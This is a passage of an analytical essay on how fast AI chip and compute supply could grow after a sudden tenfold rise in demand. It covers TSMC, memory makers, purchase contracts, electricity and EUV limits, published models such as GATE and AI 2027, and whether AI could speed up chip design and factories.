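Another danger is that AI developers slow down. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the brokerage eToro, warned that chipmakers would quickly feel it if their biggest buyers spent more slowly, which could happen because of funding costs or a deliberate slowdown in AI development. Several AI companies had called for such a slowdown that autumn, so chipmakers had to take the possibility seriously even while their customers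 were asking for more.

TSMC also keeps its prices below what customers would pay. Wei joked that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said his customers couldn't survive that. TSMC therefore allocates scarce wafers partly by judging which customers will last, so an AI company can't necessarily get more by offering a higher price. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to ordinary processors over AI chips because it expects their sales to be steadier.

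### What contracts change

A buyer can take over part of a producer's risk by paying in advance or promising to buy no matter what happens. In the invented example, the fab earns $8 billion in each year of shortage. If customers commit to buying at those prices for its first three years, the fab earns $24 billion and recovers its cost even if the shortage ends before it opens, in which case the customers bear the loss.

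Nvidia made such commitments earlier than its competitors. According to Patel, it placed orders it could not cancel or return, and may have paid deposits, while Google and Amazon were still dealing with delays to their own chips. When Google wanted many more chips for 2026, TSMC said it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more that year. Patel pieced this account together from supply-chain data and doesn't claim to know every detail. If it is right, Google could add little to its wafer supply at short notice, despite being one of the world's richest companies.

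By March 2026 Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. Its commitments have since risen to $390 billion. Long contracts now influence decisions much further up the supply chain. ASML's Fouquet said that chipmakers had secured more long-term commitments from their customers and concluded from them that demand would exceed supply until at least 2028. They are building faster as a result. ASML is receiving orders for 2028, and some customers want to order for 2029 and even 2030.

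A purchase contract protects a supplier only if the buyer can pay. Nvidia can pay for memory it no longer needs if it has saved enough of its profits, but a prolonged fall in AI spending would hurt Nvidia and its suppliers at the same time. Purchase commitments also don't make construction faster. They mainly help producers start earlier, so they affect output years after they are signed.

### Memory makers and new entrants

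Memory makers have raised their prices much more than TSMC has, and their orders for machines are growing faster. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which was 86 per cent compared with TSMC's 66 to 68 per cent. The Straits Times reports that Samsung expected its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 to be nearly nine times that of a year earlier.

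ASML expects its sales of memory-making equipment to rise by about 75 per cent in 2026, roughly twice as fast as its total revenue. In the third quarter, memory makers accounted for 46 per cent of its equipment sales. South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, accounted for 31 per cent, almost as much as Taiwan. Samsung plans to start making memory with High-NA EUV, ASML's newest and most precise type of machine, in 2028.

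These purchases are good evidence that high prices, backed by long contracts, can persuade even cautious companies to expand. The new machines add to a much larger existing stock, and some replace older ones, so the purchases don't imply a 75 per cent rise in memory output. Meanwhile, memory makers have to choose between customers, as Micron did when it gave up its consumer brand.

The most ambitious newcomer is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. According to Patel, Musk wants to produce a million wafers a month, nearly seven times the world's output of 3 nm wafers at the end of 2025. If each wafer needed 20 EUV passes, Terafab would need about 230 EUV machines running at 130 wafers an hour, or about 410 at Patel's slower speed. ASML plans to make only about 260 for all its customers from 2026 to 2028. To reach his goal this decade, Musk would have to take most of the machines that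 TSMC, Samsung and others expect to get, unless his chips need far fewer EUV passes.

A newcomer also has to learn how to make the chips. Wei says that it takes about five years to choose a technology, test it, prepare the capacity and reach high output, and that neither government support nor money shortens the process. TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing whether it could use Terafab's planned capacity, but insisted on running the factory itself, according to 张. Such a deal could give Terafab an experienced operator and save it some of those years, but Terafab would still need the same machines from ASML.

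## What a sudden rise in AI demand could yield now

Suppose that in December 2026 AI systems become so productive that buyers would pay ten times today's price for the compute to run them. At that price, it would be worth paying to avoid nearly any delay. If today's rent pays for a data centre in four years (an assumed figure), ten times the rent would pay for it in about five months, ignoring running costs. But factories, contracts and power lines would still limit how much compute buyers could get.

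### The starting point

By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. If the stock grew 2.7-fold in 2026, it is now about 54 million. Roughly 40 million of those are running if chips take three months to go into use. The figures below are scaled so that the running stock at the start equals 100.

The scenario assumes that production lines are full when demand jumps. Buyers pay in advance and sign long contracts, so suppliers expand without the hesitation that makers of chip tools showed in earlier booms. Governments don't seize chips or block construction, and nobody retires a working chip while even old ones earn good money. For the moment, the scenario also assumes that AI doesn't speed up hardware production. Most of these assumptions favour the buyers, so the results are on the high side.

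### Taking over other companies' chips

A developer can get other companies' existing chips sooner than newly made ones. Taking all of them would multiply its stock by ten if it already has 10 per cent of the AI chips in the world's data centres, or by 2.5 if it has 40 per cent.

The leading developers probably each have closer to 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, seems to have used less than half of that, because Google also rents chips to cloud customers and uses others for its recommendation systems. A company with 40 per cent would therefore have much more compute than any of these developers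 had then.

Leading developers' shares of the world's AI compute are rising, however. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, and its compute grew roughly 17-fold over two years. Epoch AI also gives a simple illustration in which two leading developers start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them, grow a third faster than the world as a whole, and hold about 80 per cent within five years. As these shares rise, a leading developer can gain less by taking over existing machines when demand jumps.

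A developer would also have trouble getting most existing AI chips now. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. The developer would have few owners to negotiate with, but if AI suddenly became much more valuable, Google and Meta would want their chips for their own models. Other chips are under contract to customers, who could sublet them at a large profit but might prefer to use them.

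The chips aren't interchangeable either. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100s. A developer whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips would have to adapt that software before using the TPUs.

### The first three months

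Within a week, the higher price adds almost no hardware. The world's stock still grows by its usual 2 per cent as technicians switch on chips that companies ordered long ago.

A single developer can expand faster than the industry as a whole. Suppose it has 15 per cent of the running stock and rents another 3 per cent in the first week. The rented share would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or four sites the size of Colossus 1. Negotiating that much in a week would be a very good result, and it would increase the developer's compute by about a fifth.

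An AI company could also reassign its own machines. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI. A company with that split could almost double the compute for paying customers within days by stopping its research, though this would delay its next model.

A wafer that enters the fab on the first day still isn't a finished accelerator three months later, so buyers can only speed up chips that are already further along. If operators cut the time from sale to first use from three months to two, the running stock reaches 139 instead of 128. This adds one month of deliveries, once, and only if racks, network parts and electricity are ready. By the end of the three months, the developer might have rented enough to hold 25 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 2.3 times as much as it started with.

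### After one and two years

Chips that companies ordered because of the jump can reach customers from about the fifth month. If deliveries then ran 50 per cent above their normal path, which is already steep, the running stock would be about 340 after a year, compared with 270 on the recent trend.

The 50 per cent figure is a judgement based on earlier episodes. Sales of the H100 and H200 rose 87 per cent in nine months in 2024, but that growth used packaging lines already on order. Any extra output now would have to come on top of plans that are much larger than those of 2024.

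Advanced wafers would probably not be the tightest limit in 2027. If recent trends continued, AI would use about 31 per cent of them that year, and making 50 per cent more AI chips would raise that share to about 47 per cent. TSMC could add packaging lines in existing buildings, though some would not be ready until late in the year.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be harder to get. If HBM used a fifth of the world's memory wafers (a hypothetical figure), switching another tenth of all wafers to it would raise HBM output by half and cut ordinary memory output by an eighth. Memory makers would also need more stacking equipment and several months to process the wafers.

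The extra chips would also need about 6 gigawatts of power, five times the gas-fired generating capacity that xAI had around Memphis in early 2026. Operators could free up some of this power by unplugging ordinary servers, where the cooling can handle AI chips, or by buying out more Bitcoin miners. If they found only half the power they needed, the stock after a year would be closer to 320.

In the second year, electricity would probably become the tightest limit. If the power that new AI chips need keeps growing 1.8-fold a year from today's 20 gigawatts a year, the chips sold in the second year will need about 44 gigawatts even without a jump. Deliveries 25 per cent above the trend would raise this to 55 gigawatts. The running stock would then reach about 970 after two years, compared with 730 on the trend. Even 730 may not be achievable, because the queues for transformers, turbines and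 grid connections are longer than a year in many places. A new fab ordered after the jump would contribute almost nothing within those two years.

### After five years

Five years is long enough to build fabs, lithography machines and power stations, so the recent trend is no longer a sensible baseline. If it continued for that long, the stock of computing capacity would grow about 144-fold. If spending on AI chips instead stayed flat and chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, the stock would still grow about 11-fold.

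After a sudden rise in demand, the number of EUV machines would limit AI chip production more than money would. ASML's current plans would bring the number of machines past 700 by about 2030, enough to make roughly 200 to 360 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Phones and ordinary processors need some of that capacity, so 200 gigawatts a year is a reasonable central estimate for the fifth year.

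That is ten times today's rate. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, it will be 5.4 times as high by then, so yearly production of computing power will be 54 times today's. If production grows smoothly to that level, the world's stock of computing power will reach about 67 times its present size. The stock would reach 40 times its present size if chip production rose to only 100 gigawatts a year, and about 105 times if it rose to 360 gigawatts.

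In the central case, operators would need nearly 400 gigawatts of power for the new chips over five years, not counting cooling. AI 2027 puts the generating capacity of the whole United States at about 1,350 gigawatts in 2027. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, the chips and data centres added in the fifth year would cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of today's gross world product. Buyers would pay that only if AI were already producing enormous income.

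| Time after the jump | World stock on the recent trend | World stock after the jump | Developer's assumed share | Developer's compute (start = 1) | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 15% | 1 | – |
| One week | 102 | 102 | 18% | 1.2 | Chips already running |
| Three months | 128 | 139 | 25% | 2.3 | Chips already made or in the fab |
| One year | 270 | 340 | 35% | 8 | High-bandwidth memory, then power |
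| Two years | 730 | 970 | 40% | 26 | Electricity |
| Five years | 14,000 | 4,000 to 10,500 | 40% | 110 to 280 | EUV machines, fabs and electricity |

The developer's shares are guesses about how its negotiations would go, and at most two developers could hold 40 per cent at once. A developer that kept quadrupling its compute each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, would have 4 times as much after a year and 16 times as much after two. The jump would therefore roughly double what one successful buyer would otherwise have after the first year, mostly by taking compute from other users.

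The figures also imply a supply elasticity, e, where a tenfold increase in price multiplies output by 10^e. Towards the end of the first year, output would be 50 per cent above its normal path, which implies an elasticity of about 0.18. After five years, output would be about 14 times as high as with flat spending, which implies 1.16. The five-year elasticity would be smaller if the comparison assumed that spending would have kept growing without the jump.

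### How published models treat the speed of supply

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which a planner divides world output each year between AI, other investment and consumption. Buyers can expand the stock faster by paying more. In *GATE*, the cost of adding compute is

cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1)

where Q is the existing stock, H is the computing that a dollar would buy if there were no bottlenecks, and x is the yearly additions as a share of the stock. The parameters a and χ determine how steeply costs rise. The last chip added then costs (1 + a × x)^(χ − 1) times what it would without bottlenecks.

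The paper considers values of χ above 2; this illustration uses χ = 3 and a = 1. Growth of 2.7-fold a year corresponds to continuous additions of about 100 per cent of the stock a year, so x = 1 and the last chip costs four times the price without bottlenecks. If the price rose to ten times today's level, it would be 40 times the price without bottlenecks. Since (1 + 5.3)² ≈ 40, yearly additions would rise to 5.3 times the stock, making production immediately more than five times as high as today. With χ = 5, production would still be 2.6 times as high.

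The paper's formula allows output to grow at any speed, at a higher cost. It includes no minimum wait for making a wafer or building a fab, so it allows increases that no chipmaker could achieve in the first few months. The paper cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for fabs, but only to justify higher costs. The model also uses one-year steps, so it can't describe the first week or quarter after a jump in demand.

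The same weakness helps explain the model's most extreme result. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 per cent of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, compared with an actual share of almost 1 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and describes the model's results as conditional on its assumptions, not as forecasts. The results are more useful for the long run, where they suggest that compute investment could exceed 10 per cent of world output, close to what 200 gigawatts of chips a year would require.

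AI 2027's compute forecast estimates how fast each part of the supply chain can grow and doesn't model any response to price. In the forecast, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) both double their raw capacity each year, but growing technical difficulty reduces the effective growth to 1.65-fold. From 2028, the forecast has wafer supply slowing growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year.

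| End of year | AI 2027's forecast of the world stock (million H100-equivalents) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 |
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 54, if growth was 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 100 | – |

The later estimates come from Epoch AI's figures for chips sold. The forecast's starting stock was somewhat too high, and its projected growth was too slow. It correctly predicted that packaging and memory would be the first bottlenecks. It put annual spending on AI data centres at $1 trillion only in 2027, but spending was approaching that rate in 2026. Buyers spent more than forecast and suppliers delivered more, which suggests that higher spending can increase supply over a year or two.

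AI 2027 also forecast that the two or three largest developers would each use 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI was already using 10 to 15 per cent two years earlier, so that part of the forecast also looks plausible or slightly low.

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this growth could continue until around 2030 without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production. The largest models could then use roughly 3,000 times as much training compute as at the start of 2026.

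The 3,000-fold claim is about single models, so it could come true without total chip supply growing that much. If the world's stock grew 144-fold over five years, each of the largest training runs would need about 21 times its current share of the stock, or a longer training time. If the stock grew only 67-fold, the factor would be 45. A developer could get some of this by using a larger part of its own chips for one run, but the growth would be much harder to sustain than "feasible" suggests. Bengio and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing as an evidence gap whether chip manufacturing, energy production and investment can keep pace with AI development.

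### Could AI shorten the delays?

The scenario has so far excluded any help from AI in making hardware. But systems productive enough to justify a tenfold price could probably do some of the work of chip designers and factory engineers.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI could write better software for AI, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chip factories. An intelligence explosion, a period in which such loops make AI progress very fast, could come from software alone, from software and chip technology together, or from all three.

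| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and print new chips | About 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | About 80% | 10^5 on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and its probabilities exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. It estimates about a 75 per cent chance of an explosion using both software and chip technology, and about a 90 per cent chance of one using all three loops. The possible gains show how far the technology is from physical limits, without estimating when it could reach them. Forethought thinks chip production on Earth could grow 100,000-fold, or by five factors of ten. In the five-year scenario, the total power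 of the world's AI chips grows about 14-fold, slightly more than one factor of ten.

Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simplest model in which AI does all the research, each doubling of output takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before if the value is 1.2. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress soon slows.

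Software has another advantage in the first year because it improves every chip already running, while a better chip design improves only new ones. Studies that *GATE* cites found that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a year of progress makes existing hardware 1.7 to 2.5 times as productive. If AI doubled the pace, productivity would rise by another factor of 1.7 to 2.5 within the year, while higher prices add 27 per cent to the stock of hardware.

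#### Designing chips faster

AI is already speeding up parts of chip design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) reports that the design-software company Synopsys claims to have made one task up to 50 times as fast, and that its competitor Cadence says it cut one checking loop from five weeks to less than a day. These are company claims about selected tasks. If a task takes up a fifth of a project and becomes 20 times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.23 times as fast.

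Wang calculates what larger gains could do for a custom chip between about 2027 and 2031. The calculation divides a project into shares of its original duration and assumes a speed-up for each:

| Stage | Share of the original time | Cautious speed-up | Central speed-up | Optimistic speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying and writing the design | 15% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Checking and correcting it | 35% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
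| Layout and physical checks | 20% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| Testing the finished chip | 10% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Whole project | 100% | 1.16 | 1.47 | 2 |

The totals include 3 per cent extra time for managing the new checks. Wang emphasises that all the inputs are hypothetical, so the table illustrates the effect of bottlenecks and is not a forecast. For a project like OpenAI's first chip, which took a little over two years, the central speed-up would cut the time to about 17 months and the optimistic one to about a year. If AI did everything except fabrication and assembly instantly, the project would still take a fifth of its original time.

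Better checking could save more time than faster design if it prevents mistakes. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of chip projects worked on the first attempt. A second attempt on an advanced process takes another 14 to 20 weeks in the fab. If AI raised that rate to 50 per cent, the average project would save at least five to seven weeks. The survey had a commercial sponsor and relied on companies' own answers, so the 14 per cent may not be typical.

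But quicker chip design only helps a developer get more computing from the same supply of wafers and memory, and only after the new chip has gone through the fab. Even AI 2027, whose scenario has AI automating much of AI research in 2027, projects that this will raise the average chip's efficiency that year only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, which is 9 per cent more computing from the same silicon.

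#### Running and building factories faster

The evidence for quick gains inside fabs is weaker. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys report running some mask calculations 40 to 60 times as fast, but wafers still spend the same number of weeks going through the machines. Wang cites an industry analysis which found that AI raised equipment output by about 3 to 5 per cent in selected uses. If every bottleneck machine gained 5 per cent from the fifth month, the world's stock after a year would be about 350 instead of 340.

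CoinTerra went from tape-out to tested chips in 49 days, which may be a sign that better scheduling could cut the time wafers spend waiting. But in a shortage, the owner of a full fab would probably use any improvement to process more wafers instead of finishing each one sooner.

The strongest case for much faster production depends on robots. Forethought argues that if robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. If they also improve their own technology, each doubling takes less time than the last. Human workers don't multiply that way, so past construction times may be a poor guide to what such an industry could do. Forethought considers it plausible that doubling times would eventually fall to months or less.

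That argument is convincing about the direction of change but is little help in predicting the next five years. If robots could do 1 per cent of the necessary construction and tool making today, which is surely too generous, and their capacity doubled every year, they would need almost seven years to match the present industry. If it doubled every six months, they would need a little over three. The early doublings would also have to rely on ordinary factories, and the robots would need chips and motors that other buyers want.

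Forethought expects chip production to be the last feedback loop that AI automates, because the work is so varied and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. It also notes that specialists in chip technology often teach their skills directly to apprentices, so AI companies have little data for training AI to replace them. Making the mirrors for EUV machines is probably among the hardest work to automate.

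AI could still help before robots replace the workforce, for example by planning construction, finding faults in new production lines and training technicians. If this help brought yearly output to 200 gigawatts of chips after four years instead of five, and growth continued at the same pace, the world's stock after five years would be about 100 times today's instead of 67. The help would make hardly any difference in the first year, because most of the machines needed to make that year's chips are already in place or on order.
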